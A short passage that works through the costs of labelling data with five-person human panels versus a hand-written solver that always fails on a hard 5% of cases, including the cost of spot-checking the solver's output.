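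The cost of a label could easily change the result. Suppose that a human label costs $1, a solver costs $5,000 to write, and the solver is always wrong on one difficult type of case, which makes up 5% of cases. With five labellers per case, $5,000 pays for 1,000 human-labelled cases. About 50 of these will be difficult, and if the labellers' errors are independent, the panel will label about 47 of them correctly. For the same money, the solver can label a million cases, but it will get all 50,000 difficult ones wrong. Another $500 would pay a panel of five to check 100 of the solver's labels on real cases, and the panel would probably find four or five errors.
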